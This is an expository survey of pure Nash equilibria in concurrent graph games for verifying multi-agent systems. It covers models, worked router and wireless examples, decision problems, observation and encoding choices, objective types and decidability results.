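# Pure Nash equilibria in concurrent games and the verification of multi-agent systems

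## Concurrent games and pure Nash equilibria

A concurrent game is a mathematical model of a system whose components, called players, act at the same time. At each step every player picks an action, and these actions together determine the next state of the system. This repeats forever, and each player has preferences over the infinite run that results. A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player and none involving chance, such that no player can gain by changing only her own plan. Computer scientists use concurrent games and pure Nash equilibria to work out how a system of self-interested components can be expected to behave, and whether that behaviour is acceptable.

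The older way of verifying such systems does not account for self-interest. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, rather than testing it on a sample of cases. For a system that must react to its surroundings, the usual method sets up a game between the system and its environment, and gives the environment the exact opposite of the system's objective. The environment is "considered hostile" (Ummels, 2008, *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*). A strategy that wins against every behaviour of the environment is a correct controller. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) gives the example of an automated dam whose opponent controls the rain and the requests for power. The dam avoids a flood by releasing water whenever the level is high. Rain has no objectives, but treating it as an opponent ensures that the dam can withstand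 any weather that actually occurs.

The assumption fits less well when the environment contains other designed systems. Brice extends the example to a whole electricity grid, where consumers dislike outages and private dam operators lose money if they get too few chances to sell. None of them wants to break the grid, but a company might still run its dam without being asked if that took sales from a competitor. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, makes the same point about robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, where each agent pursues her own objective and has no particular interest in spoiling the others'. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) suggest in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* that treating every component as a competitor may be too restrictive, because it rules out cooperation. A verifier that does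 this rejects designs that would have worked, since very few components can guarantee anything against a coalition of all the others. Assuming that all components will cooperate is no better, because the verifier then accepts designs that fail as soon as one component pursues its own interest.

### The model

The standard definition for the many-player case comes from Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*. A concurrent game consists of

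- a set of states, a finite set of players and a finite set of actions;
- a function Mov, where Mov(s, A) is the non-empty set of actions available to player A in state s;
- a transition table Tab, where Tab(s, m) is the state that follows s when the players make the joint move m, with one available action for each player;
- for each player, a preference relation: a reflexive and transitive ranking of infinite sequences of states, which may leave some of them incomparable.

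A game is turn-based if, in every state, at most one player has more than one available action. Chess is turn-based, but a game in which two radios decide whether to transmit in the same time slot is not.

In the router example, devices A and B share a channel in a small network, and a router C decides which of them gets it. In the initial state s0, each device either stays quiet (action 0) or requests the channel (action 1). If exactly one device requests it, the network moves to state x. If neither does, or if both do and the requests cancel out, the network moves to the final state ok. In x, the router grants the channel either to A, which leads to the final state pA, or to B, which leads to the final state pB. Each final state loops back to itself forever, because runs in this model are infinite. A wins if the run reaches pA, B wins if it reaches pB, and C wins if it reaches ok. Each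 player's only preference is for winning over losing.

A play is an infinite sequence of states that the table allows, and a history is a finite beginning of a play. From s0 the router example has only three plays:

- s0, ok, ok, …
- s0, x, pA, pA, …
- s0, x, pB, pB, …

A pure strategy for a player is a function that assigns to every history one action available to her in its last state. In the definition of Bouyer and colleagues, histories record states but not actions, so players see the effect of what the others did but not who did it. The researchers consider this realistic for distributed systems. In state x, the router has seen the history "s0, x" whichever device asked, so its strategy must make the same grant in both cases. If the router could see who asked, it would have more strategies, and the equilibria would change.

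A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player. As nothing is left to chance, a profile σ and a starting state s determine exactly one play, the outcome Out(s, σ). Now let player A replace her strategy by some other strategy τ while everyone else keeps theirs, and write σ[A ↦ τ] for the new profile. With ≲ for A's preference relation, so that π ≲ ρ means that ρ is at least as good for A as π, the profile σ is a Nash equilibrium from s if

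Out(s, σ[A ↦ τ]) ≲ Out(s, σ)

for every player A and every strategy τ of that player.

When a player deviates, the other players' strategies stay fixed, but their actions may change. A strategy also covers histories that the profile never produces, including those that arise only after a deviation. A player considering a deviation must therefore account for the responses already included in the others' strategies. The definition is also slightly stricter than "no player can do better". Every deviation must lead to a play that is worse or equally good for the deviating player, so a deviation to an incomparable play already breaks the equilibrium. Bouyer and colleagues note that one could instead forbid only strict improvements, and that the two versions coincide when each player's ranking compares every pair of plays.

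### The equilibria of the router example

Each device has a choice only in s0, and the router has one only in x, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles.

| A in s0 | B in s0 | C in x grants to | Final state | Winner | Who gains by deviating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | ok | C | A, by asking |
| 0 | 0 | B | ok | C | B, by asking |
| 1 | 1 | A | ok | C | A, by staying quiet |
| 1 | 1 | B | ok | C | B, by staying quiet |
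| 1 | 0 | A | pA | A | nobody |
| 1 | 0 | B | pB | B | nobody |
| 0 | 1 | A | pA | A | nobody |
| 0 | 1 | B | pB | B | nobody |

Exactly four profiles are equilibria, and all four pass through x. If a profile ends in ok, the devices have made the same choice. C's strategy still contains a grant for x, even though the play never gets there, and the device favoured by that grant can change its own action, steer the play into x and win. So no profile that ends in ok is an equilibrium. If the play goes through x, the favoured device has already won. The other device can only turn the play towards ok, where it also loses, and C loses under either grant, so no player can gain by deviating.

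Some of these equilibria look odd. In the seventh row, B asks for the channel and C gives it to A, who did not ask. B gains nothing from her request, but she would gain nothing from staying silent either. A Nash equilibrium can include pointless actions like this because it only requires that no player can do better by changing her action alone.

An ordinary search through the graph finds a path to ok. The table shows that the network can reach ok only if A or B passes up a win that she could have had by changing one action.

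### A game without a pure equilibrium

The router example has pure Nash equilibria, but some concurrent games have none. In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins if the coins match, and Odd wins if they differ. The concurrent game has an initial state, where each player has two actions, and two final states, "match" and "differ". In each of the four pure profiles, the losing player would have won by turning her own coin over, so none of them is an equilibrium.

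Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium because the players choose simultaneously. If Odd moved second and saw Even's coin, the game would be turn-based and would have a pure equilibrium in which Odd always chooses the opposite side and Even cannot prevent it. The transition from s0 in the router example has the same form as matching pennies, with equal actions leading one way and unequal actions the other. It does not rule out a pure equilibrium there, because the router's grant leaves one device with nothing to gain by changing its action.

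Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that a finite one-shot game always has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and players compare mixed strategies by expected payoff. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability one half, and neither can improve on an expected payoff of zero. In Nash's proof, one tuple of strategies counters another if each strategy in it gives its player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies in the countered tuple. An equilibrium is a tuple that counters itself. The proof obtains such a tuple from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires the set of tuples countering any given tuple to be convex. Randomisation makes this set convex. The midpoint between heads and tails, for example, is a mixed strategy but not a pure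 one. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an equilibrium in pure strategies, and whether one exists has to be determined for each game.

### Three decision problems

Bouyer and colleagues organise the subject around three yes-or-no questions. Each takes a concurrent game and a starting state s.

- The value problem: given a player A and a play π, does A have a strategy all of whose outcomes from s are at least as good for her as π, whatever the other players do?
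- The existence problem: does the game have a Nash equilibrium from s?
- The constrained existence problem: given two plays for each player, a lower and an upper bound, does the game have a Nash equilibrium from s whose outcome lies between the two bounds in that player's own ranking, for every player at once?

The value problem is the traditional adversarial problem of whether a given player can guarantee a threshold whatever the other players do. In the router example, with a winning play as the threshold, the answer is no for all three players, because neither A nor B can force a grant from C, and C cannot control whether the play enters x. A purely adversarial analysis gives only these negative answers, but the answer to the existence problem is yes, with four witnesses.

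A designer's questions can usually be stated as constrained existence problems. For example, we can ask whether C can win in equilibrium by taking the play that ends in ok as C's lower bound and leaving A and B unrestricted. The answer is no for C, but yes if we ask the same question about A. When each player either wins or loses, the bounds are zeros and ones, and Bhaduri asks whether there is an equilibrium whose payoff vector lies between two given vectors of bits.

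Finding one equilibrium may not be enough, because two equilibria of the same game can differ a great deal. Nash observed that all equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, but that this need not hold in other games. Bouyer and colleagues model two wireless devices that can each raise their transmission power from level 1 to level 2, with a payoff that trades bandwidth against energy. The model has two families of pure equilibria: both devices stay at level 1 forever, or both go up to level 2 and remain there. An algorithm that returned only one equilibrium would not tell the engineer about the other family. Ummels made the same objection to an earlier algorithm by Chatterjee and colleagues, which may return an equilibrium in which every player loses even when the same game has others in which every player wins.

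Turn-based games always have a pure equilibrium when a finite automaton can recognise their objectives, as is common in verification. Deciding whether one exists is therefore trivial, as Alluwaym and colleagues remark, and an engineer learns something only by asking whether some equilibrium satisfies given constraints. In concurrent games a pure equilibrium may not exist, so both questions are informative.

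### From Nash to concurrent games on graphs

Players in Nash's games choose once, but verification needs games in which players keep choosing for as long as the system runs. For decades, verification researchers studied such games almost entirely in zero-sum form. Bhaduri traces the concurrent game structure, the graph with its transition table, to 1997 work by Alur and colleagues on open systems, which interact with an environment. The logic ATL, which describes what groups of players can bring about in such structures, expresses mainly zero-sum properties. Researchers later gave players their own preferences. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that turn-based games with automaton-recognisable objectives have pure Nash equilibria, and gave an algorithm for finding one.

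In 2008, Ummels added the bounds to the question, still for turn-based games. He showed that the constrained problem can be solved in polynomial time if each player has a Büchi objective, which means the player wants to visit some set of target states infinitely often. For concurrent games, Fisman and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides the constrained problem for pure strategies in doubly exponential time.

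Bouyer, Brenguier and Markey came to concurrent games through timed games, in which every player proposes a delay and an action, and the player with the shortest delay determines the next move. Nobody knows beforehand who that will be, so a turn-based model does not fit. *Nash Equilibria for Reachability Objectives in Multi-player Timed Games* (2010) computes equilibria for players who each want to reach some target, by building a finite concurrent game from the timed one. *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Büchi Objectives* (2011), written with Ummels, decides in polynomial time whether an equilibrium exists when players choose simultaneously and have Büchi objectives. *Concurrent Games with Ordered Objectives*, by the same four authors, deals with players who have several goals and a ranking over which of them are met, such as "as many as possible".

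The 2015 article brought these lines of work together using a construction that turns a game with many players into a two-player game. One player proposes joint moves for the original players, and the other tries to show that one of them would gain by deviating. Ten years later, Bhaduri started from the article's complexity results and used its construction to look for equilibria in which at least a given number of players win.

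## Choosing the model: observation, encoding and chance

Before running an algorithm, an engineer has to decide what the players observe, how to encode the transition table, whether moves are simultaneous, and whether anything happens by chance. These decisions can change which equilibria a game has or how hard they are to find.

### Seeing actions or only their effects

In the router example, C knows that the network has entered state x but not which device sent the request. If C also sees who asked, its strategy must specify a grant for when A asked and a grant for when B asked, which gives C four strategies instead of two. With two actions for each device, there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 profiles. Each cell below gives the final state and any player who gains by deviating alone.

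| A, B in s0 | C always grants to A | C always grants to B | C grants to the device that asked | C grants to the device that stayed quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | ok; A gains | ok; B gains | ok; A and B gain | ok; nobody |
| 1, 1 | ok; A gains | ok; B gains | ok; nobody | ok; A and B gain |
| 1, 0 | pA; nobody | pB; nobody | pA; nobody | pB; nobody |
| 0, 1 | pA; nobody | pB; nobody | pB; nobody | pA; nobody |

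Ten profiles are equilibria, and two of them end in ok, which no equilibrium reached before. If both devices plan to stay quiet, a lone request must come from a device that has deviated, and C grants the channel to the other one. If both plan to ask, a lone request means that the silent device has deviated, and C grants the channel to the one that asked. The deviating device loses in both cases. A router that sees only x cannot adapt its grant in this way. Whether C can win in equilibrium therefore depends on what C can observe, even when the network is the same.

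The modeller can get the same effect without changing the definition of a strategy by replacing x with two states, xA for a lone request from A and xB for a lone request from B, with the same two grants available in each. A strategy based on states can then make different grants in xA and xB, so the sixteen profiles and ten equilibria return. Bouyer and colleagues point out that this works in general, because a state can record the joint move that led to it, and they therefore consider state-based strategies the more general choice. But splitting a state only to make the model easier to read may add equilibria that the real components cannot play, because they cannot tell the two states apart.

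Extra observation adds equilibria without removing any, at least when each player simply wins or loses. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*, prove that every equilibrium in state-based strategies is still an equilibrium when players can also see actions. The other players still react only to states, so a deviating player who watches actions can't bring about any play that she couldn't bring about by watching states. The four equilibria of the original router example therefore reappear in the first two columns of the table.

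What players observe also affects how hard the analysis is. With parity goals, every state has a number, and a player wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. If players see actions, the constrained existence problem for these goals is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. If they see only states, Bouyer and colleagues show that the problem is complete for polynomial time with parallel NP queries. This means it is among the hardest problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by sending one batch of questions to an NP solver, all chosen before any is answered.

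The observation model matters because it determines how well players can identify a deviator. If they see everyone's actions, they know who deviated and can unite against her. If they see only states, there may be several suspects, and the others need a single response that prevents every suspect from gaining. Models where players receive a public signal that reveals part of the joint move fall in between.

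### Equivalent models with different equilibria

Ordinary verification would treat the network with one state x and the network with xA and xB as the same system. It labels each state with the basic facts that hold there, such as "A has the channel". Two models are bisimilar if their states can be matched so that the initial states match, matching states have the same labels, and the same joint action always leads from matching states to matching states. Here x matches both xA and xB. Bisimilar models satisfy the same formulas of standard temporal logics, which describe how facts change along a run. Model checkers therefore often shrink a model to a smaller bisimilar one before analysing it. In the router network, this would merge xA and xB and remove both equilibria in which C wins.

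Merging can even remove every equilibrium, as Gutierrez and colleagues show with a three-player game. Player 1 wants a fact p to hold at some point, player 2 wants q to hold at some point, and player 3 wants neither ever to hold. If players 1 and 2 both choose action a at the start, the play ends in a state where neither fact holds. If player 1 alone switches to b, the play enters a state s, and if player 2 alone switches, it enters s′. The game continues in the same way from both states. Player 3 selects one of the other two players and guesses whether that player is now choosing a or b. If the guess is wrong, the selected player reaches her goal; otherwise, neither fact ever holds.

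As long as s and s′ are separate, the game has an equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 both start with a. Player 3 plans to select player 2 in s and player 1 in s′. If player 1 deviates, the play enters s, where only player 2 can still reach her goal, so player 1 gains nothing. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

After the merge, player 3 has to select the same player whoever deviated. Consider any profile of the merged game:

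- If p or q holds at some point, player 3 could have guessed correctly and won, so she gains by changing her guess.
- If neither ever holds, the player whom player 3 plans to select can steer the play into the merged state, unless it goes there already, and choose the action that player 3 does not guess.

In each case some player gains by deviating, so the merged game has no equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues note that the same example shows that alternating bisimulation, an equivalence other researchers designed specifically for strategic behaviour, does not preserve the existence of equilibria either.

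Their remedy is to change what a strategy may depend on.

| A player's action depends on | Do bisimilar models have the same equilibria? | Does the three-player game have an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| the states visited | not always | yes before the merge, no after it |
| the joint actions taken | yes | yes, before and after |
| the labels of the states visited | yes | no, before or after |
| the states visited, but with the same action after bisimilar histories | yes | no, before or after |

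The proof for action-based strategies uses the fact that bisimilar models allow exactly the same sequences of joint actions, so each player has the same strategies in both. A profile then produces the same sequence of actions in both models, and a deviation that benefits a player in one also benefits that player in the other. The argument for labels is similar. The last definition works because player 3 is no longer allowed to treat s and s′ differently.

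All three repairs make it safe to merge states, but the example has an equilibrium under some of them and not under others, so the modeller still has to establish what the real components can observe. EVE, an equilibrium checker from the same research group, uses action-based strategies, so its answers apply to systems in which every component observes every action.

The problem does not arise for state-based strategies in two-player games with temporal-logic goals, because each player knows that any deviation from the plan must come from the other. A profile is then an equilibrium exactly when, for each player who loses, the opponent's strategy defeats every strategy she could use. Gutierrez and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the problem can still arise with two players if the goals refer to actions as well as labels. State-based strategies are also safe in iterated Boolean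 games, where each player repeatedly sets her own true-or-false variables.

### Writing out the transition table

Bouyer and colleagues assume a transition table that lists every joint move separately. The number of entries for a state is the product of the numbers of actions available to each player there. In the router network, s0 needs four entries with two devices and 2ⁿ with n devices, which is more than a billion for thirty devices. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the game may therefore take exponential time in the number of components.

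A more compact encoding gives each state an ordered list of formulas, each paired with a next state. The formulas combine statements of the form "player A chooses action m" using "and", "or" and "not". The game moves to the state paired with the first true formula, and the last formula is always true, so that the game never gets stuck. For s0 in the router example the list has two lines:

- if exactly one device requests the channel, go to x;
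- otherwise, go to ok.

The same two lines work for any number of devices, and the length of the first formula grows only with about the square of that number. This saving depends on the system being regular. If the next state varies irregularly from one joint move to another, there is no pattern that a formula can use to shorten the table. Bouyer and colleagues point out that no encoding can be short for every table.

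When the input is a full table, the constrained existence problem takes polynomial time for Büchi goals and is NP-complete for reachability and safety goals, where a player wants to reach or avoid certain states. When the input is written more compactly with formulas, the problem is PSPACE-hard for all three. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and researchers generally believe that it is larger than NP. The game itself is no harder, but complexity is measured relative to the length of its description, which is now shorter. Bouyer and colleagues keep the full table partly because the compact encoding hides the differences between goals.

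The hardness proof turns a logical formula with alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers into a game. One player, here called the prover, chooses values for the "there exists" variables. Each variable adds two more players, all of whom want to reach a state that the prover wants to avoid. The value of a "for all" variable depends on whether the number of players choosing a certain action is odd or even, so almost any player can change it alone. This rule can be written as a short formula, but a table for it needs exponentially many entries.

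Once all variables have values, a deviating player can challenge any clause of the formula, and the prover must answer with a part of that clause that is true. The prover may claim that a variable x is true. If it is, the player who moves next could not have brought the play this far alone, so that player is not the deviator and follows the plan, under which the prover wins. If x is false, that player could be the deviator and could now win. The prover therefore wins in some equilibrium exactly when the formula is true. The proof depends on players seeing only states, since otherwise they would know at once who had deviated.

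### Turns or simultaneous moves

Bouyer and colleagues illustrate simultaneous moves with two models of wireless networks. For the power-control model introduced earlier, they give the payoff of device i as

(R / powerᵢ) · (1 − e^(−0.5γᵢ))^L

where R is the transmission rate, L is the number of bits in a packet, and γᵢ compares the strength of the device's signal with interference and noise. More power improves a device's own signal, but it costs energy and disturbs the other device. Both devices can go from level 1 to level 2 in the same step, without either having seen the other do so. In a turn-based model, the second device would know the first one's new level before choosing its own.

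In the medium-access model, two devices share a channel and each has enough energy for one attempt to send. In every time slot, each device either transmits or waits, and if both transmit, both attempts fail. Two devices that plan to transmit in the same slot are not in equilibrium, because either could wait for the other to use up its energy and then send successfully. A device that never transmits also rules out equilibrium, since it could use a slot that the other leaves free. In every equilibrium, therefore, both devices succeed, in different slots. In a turn-based model, the second device would see the first one's choice and could always avoid a collision by waiting, so the model would leave out the main problem that the protocol has to solve.

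The states of both models record each device's power or remaining energy, which shows what the device did. A deviator therefore cannot go unidentified, as she can in the router example. In these models, simultaneous moves change the information a device has when it chooses.

When solving the value problem, a modeller can replace simultaneous moves with turns, letting the player whose guarantee is being checked choose first and her opponents respond. This does not change the answer, because a guarantee must hold whatever the opponents do, even if they happen to guess her action. But the same replacement can create equilibria that the real system lacks, as in matching pennies.

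If a system's players take turns, a turn-based model is the better choice. An unexpected move then immediately shows who deviated, and it makes no difference whether players see actions or states. For parity goals, the constrained existence problem is NP-complete in turn-based games.

### Allowing chance

Chance can enter a model through its transitions, for example if a radio packet gets lost with some probability, or through strategies that choose actions at random. Bouyer and colleagues exclude both. Their method determines who could have caused the states the players have seen. If a device is supposed to request the channel with probability one half, neither a request nor silence shows that it has deviated.

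For stochastic games, where transitions involve chance, Ummels and Wojtczak proved that the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable with reachability or Büchi goals, for both pure and randomised strategies. Tools such as PRISM-games can analyse stochastic games, but no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every such game.

Randomised strategies can provide equilibria where pure strategies do not, but they cause similar trouble even when the transitions are deterministic. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games* (Bouyer, Markey and Stan, 2014) gives an example in which two players each choose one of two tasks. The first player can complete either task alone, while the second can only earn a share by joining her. The first wants their choices to differ and the second wants them to match, so the only equilibrium is randomised, as in matching pennies.

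The paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether a concurrent game has a randomised equilibrium in which one designated player receives her maximum payoff. This holds even with three players and rewards of only 0 or 1 in the final states. An earlier undecidability proof by Ummels and Wojtczak, for turn-based games, needed 14 players and more general rewards. The new result depends on simultaneous moves, because the same question can be decided in polynomial time for turn-based games with 0/1 rewards. It can also be decided in polynomial time for concurrent games if strategies must be pure.

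Randomisation does not guarantee an equilibrium either if a game can go on forever. In the paper's hide-or-run game, player 0 hides or runs home in each round, while player 1, who has one bullet, waits or shoots. Player 1 wins if she shoots while he is running, and loses if she shoots while he is hiding or if he gets home. Suppose she would rather wait forever than lose. Player 0 can make his chance of winning as close to 1 as he likes by running with a very small probability in each round, so in an equilibrium he would have to win with certainty. But then player 1 would gain by shooting in a round where he might run, or by waiting forever if he never runs. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even in randomised strategies. The researchers use games of this kind as building blocks to show that the plain existence problem, too, is undecidable for three players and rewards of −1, 0 and 1.

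A player cannot gain by randomising her deviation from a pure Nash equilibrium, so restricting the analysis to pure equilibria does not require assuming that a deviating component behaves predictably. If she chooses at random while the others keep their pure strategies, each play that can result is one she could also have produced with a pure deviation, and the equilibrium condition ensures that none of these is better for her. Her expected payoff is an average over such plays, so it cannot be higher than her equilibrium payoff. Bouyer, Markey and Stan prove that checking pure deviations is also enough when the profile itself is randomised, provided that all rewards in the final states are non-negative.

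## Stating what each player wants

After fixing the states and moves, the engineer has to describe which plays each player prefers. There are usually infinitely many plays, so this ranking needs a short description.

### One objective per player

The simplest way to describe what a player wants is with a single objective, which is the set of plays that count as a win. The player prefers every play in the set to every play outside it, and has no preference between two wins or two losses. Bouyer and colleagues define most objectives using two sets. For a play ρ, Occ(ρ) is the set of states that ρ visits at least once, and Inf(ρ) is the set of states that it visits infinitely often. The examples below concern a robot that carries supplies around a hospital and shares the corridors and lifts with other robots.

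| Objective | The player wins if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Occ contains a state from a target set T | The robot reaches the pharmacy at least once |
| Safety | Occ contains no state from T | It never collides with anything |
| Büchi | Inf contains a state from T | It returns to its charger again and again |
| Co-Büchi | Inf contains no state from T | It takes a wrong turn only finitely often |
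| Parity | the smallest number on any state in Inf is even | It keeps having full repairs, or its breakdowns stop and it keeps delivering |
| Streett | for every pair (Qᵢ, Rᵢ), if Inf contains a state from Qᵢ, it also contains one from Rᵢ | Every ward that keeps calling keeps receiving deliveries |
| Rabin | for at least one pair (Qᵢ, Rᵢ), Inf contains a state from Qᵢ and none from Rᵢ | It keeps using some lift that gets stuck only finitely often |
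| Muller | the set of colours on the states in Inf is on a given list | The floors it keeps visiting are exactly 1 and 2, or exactly 3 and 4 |
| Boolean circuit | the circuit outputs "true" when exactly the inputs for the states in Inf are true | It keeps going in for maintenance, or, if calls keep coming, so do deliveries |

In the parity example, full repairs have the number 0, breakdowns 1, deliveries 2 and all other states 3. If the robot breaks down infinitely often, it wins only if it is also fully repaired infinitely often. If breakdowns and full repairs both eventually stop, it must keep delivering forever to win. A Büchi objective is the special case with 0 on the target states and 1 elsewhere.

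Of the nine objectives, only reachability and safety can be decided by a single visit to a state. The other seven ignore any finite beginning of the play, so a robot with a co-Büchi objective can take a thousand wrong turns and still win. If a single collision is unacceptable, the engineer needs a safety objective.

Several of these objectives are opposites of each other. A player fails a reachability objective exactly when she meets the safety objective with the same target set, and the same holds for Büchi and co-Büchi, and for Streett and Rabin with the same pairs. These pairs matter for equilibria because players who punish a deviator pursue the opposite of her objective.

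None of the nine objectives depends on the order in which the robot visits states. To require the robot to disinfect itself between leaving an isolation ward and entering another ward, the engineer can record in each state whether it still needs to disinfect itself, or use a finite automaton that reads the play and determines whether the robot wins. Bouyer and colleagues allow deterministic Büchi and Rabin automata for this purpose.

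### Ranking several objectives

A real component often has several goals and may not achieve all of them. An ordered objective is a list of n objectives together with a preorder (a reflexive and transitive relation) on vectors of n bits. Each play receives a vector with a 1 for each objective it meets and a 0 for each it misses. The player compares plays by using the preorder to compare their vectors.

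Suppose the robot has three Büchi objectives, listed in this order: to keep delivering medicine, to keep delivering meals and to keep delivering laundry. The robot keeps delivering only medicine in a play with vector (1,0,0), and only meals and laundry in a play with vector (0,1,1). The preorder determines which play is better for the robot.

| Preorder | w is at least as good as v if | Distinct levels for n objectives | (1,0,0) against (0,1,1) |
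|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | w meets all objectives, or v does not | 2 | equally good |
| Disjunction | w meets some objective, or v meets none | 2 | equally good |
| Counting | w meets at least as many objectives as v | n + 1 | (0,1,1) is better |
| Subset | w meets every objective that v meets | 2ⁿ | incomparable |
| Maximise | the last objective on the list that w meets is at least as far down as the last one v meets | n + 1 | (0,1,1) is better |
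| Lexicographic | v = w, or w meets the first objective on which they differ | 2ⁿ | (1,0,0) is better |

In the last two rows, a lexicographic player lists her most important objective first, while a maximising player lists it last.

The maximise preorder can also represent some numerical payoffs. In the power-control game, devices can raise their power but never lower it, so every play eventually stays in one state forever. For each device, the engineer can group the states by payoff, order the groups from lowest to highest, and give each group a Büchi objective. The maximise preorder over these objectives then ranks plays exactly as the payoff formula does.

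All six preorders are monotonic, so meeting additional objectives never makes a play worse for the player. A monotonic preorder would be wrong for a robot whose operator pays a fee for each lift it keeps using and wants it to use exactly one. A Boolean circuit can describe such a preference by taking the bits of v and w as inputs and outputting 1 if w is at least as good as v.

Circuits can express every preorder on bit vectors, but they may be large. For n objectives, Bouyer and colleagues give an upper bound of 2²ⁿ⁺³ · n on the size, or about 84 million when n is ten. The six preorders in the table all have circuits of polynomial size. For a monotonic preorder, the circuit needs negations only on the bits of v, and this restriction makes some equilibrium problems easier.

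### When two plays are incomparable

Under the subset preorder, (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) are incomparable, meaning that the robot neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Which profiles are equilibria then depends on the definition the engineer uses. Under the strict definition of Bouyer and colleagues, a profile is not an equilibrium if a player can deviate to an incomparable play. The lenient alternative rules out a profile only if a player can deviate to a strictly better play.

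In a one-player game, the robot chooses once between a medicine route with vector (1,0,0) and a meals-and-laundry route with vector (0,1,1). These vectors are incomparable under the subset preorder, and the robot can deviate from either route to the other. The game therefore has no equilibrium under the strict definition, but both routes are equilibria under the lenient definition. If a third route met all three objectives, it would be the only equilibrium under either definition.

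Bruyère and Raskin (2025) argue for the lenient definition in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, using a one-player game of this kind, because they consider it unsatisfactory for such a simple game to have no equilibrium. The strict definition also has an advantage. Bouyer and colleagues observe that a strict equilibrium for the subset preorder is also an equilibrium for every other monotonic preorder on the same objectives. A player who deviates from it meets no new objectives, and a monotonic preorder cannot rank that as an improvement. Lenient equilibria do not have this property. For example, the medicine route stops being an equilibrium if the robot ranks outcomes by how many objectives they meet.

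An engineer who knows the players' objectives but not how they trade them off can therefore use both definitions. An equilibrium that passes the strict test with the subset preorder is stable for any monotonic trade-off. The lenient test is better for ruling out bad behaviour, because it accepts every equilibrium that could arise when each player strictly prefers meeting additional objectives, as counting and lexicographic players do. If no lenient equilibrium leads to a collision, no equilibrium under any of those rankings does.

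### Goals that compare numbers of visits

The objectives so far depend on which states occur, or on what a finite automaton can track. Some natural goals require unbounded counting. For example, the robot may have to return exactly as many trolleys as it takes. A Presburger formula can express this goal. It is a statement about whole numbers that uses addition and comparison but does not multiply variables. A Presburger objective applies such a formula to the number of visits to each state, and the player loses if any of the counts in the formula is infinite.

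Bouyer and colleagues prove that the value, existence and constrained existence problems are undecidable for these objectives. They do this by turning a two-counter machine into a game. Such a machine has a finite program and two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

For each counter i, the game has two sets of states, Sᵢ and Tᵢ. Visiting Sᵢ increases the counter and visiting Tᵢ decreases it, so its value is the number of visits to Sᵢ minus the number of visits to Tᵢ. Player B wants to reach the machine's halting state. Players A₁ and A₂ each want the play to visit the two sets for their own counter the same finite number of times.

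The game still has to make B follow the program when it tests a counter for zero. At each test, B announces the result, and Aᵢ can respond by leaving the simulation:

- If B announces that the counter is positive, Aᵢ can move to a state where the play stays forever. She wins there if the counter is actually zero, because her two numbers are then equal.
- If B announces that the counter is zero, Aᵢ can move to a branch with more states from Sᵢ and Tᵢ. If the counter is actually positive, she can use them to make the numbers equal and win. If it really is zero, entering the branch makes the numbers unequal for good and she loses.

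Aᵢ therefore gains by leaving if and only if B has announced a false result. In the proof, the machine can halt only when both counters are positive, so A₁ and A₂ lose if the simulation reaches the end. An equilibrium in which B wins and they both lose has to simulate the machine correctly until it halts. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for the constrained existence problem would solve the halting problem.

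The players in this construction take turns, so simultaneous moves are not the cause. To extend the result to the plain existence problem, Bouyer and colleagues use a two-player zero-sum version and add a round of matching pennies at the start.

### Energy, prices, discounted sums and averages

Engineers often want to measure battery charge, cost or throughput. Whether equilibria remain computable depends on how the preference combines these quantities over time.

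With an energy objective, each move adds to or subtracts from a player's store, which starts at zero, and the player loses if the store ever falls below zero. Brice gives the example of a hydrogen plant that must always have enough fuel in its tank when a delivery robot comes to collect some. He proves in his thesis that the constrained existence problem is undecidable for energy games, even when the only constraint is that one particular player loses.

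This proof also simulates a two-counter machine. For each counter, two players have energy levels equal to its value, and one of them announces the result of each zero test. If she says "positive" when the counter is zero, the next move takes her energy below zero, and she would have done better to stay in a safe loop at the start. If she says "zero" when the counter is positive, the other player can spend a unit of energy to leave the simulation and win.

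No algorithm can decide in every case whether an energy game has an equilibrium with the required result, but a search will eventually find one if it exists. Brice shows that any equilibrium in an energy game can be replaced by one with the same winners in which every player needs only finite memory. A program can therefore list finite-memory strategy profiles one by one and check each in polynomial time. If no equilibrium has the required result, the program may run forever.

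Accumulated cost is easier to handle when it can never go down. In *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Priced Games*, Klimoš, Larsen and colleagues study concurrent games in which every move has a non-negative whole-number price for each player, and each player wants to reach her goal as cheaply as possible. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. The algorithm tracks how much each player can still spend before she would prefer to deviate. A finite automaton can do this because these budgets never grow. An energy store, by contrast, can rise and fall without limit, so it can act as a counter.

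In one example, player 1 chooses between three first moves that cost her 7, 5 or 3. Player 2 then chooses whether player 1's next move costs 1 or 4, at no cost to herself. In one equilibrium, player 2 always chooses 1 and player 1 takes the first move that costs 3, for a total cost of 4. In another, player 1's total is 6, because player 2 plans to choose 4 after the move that costs 3 and 1 after the move that costs 5.

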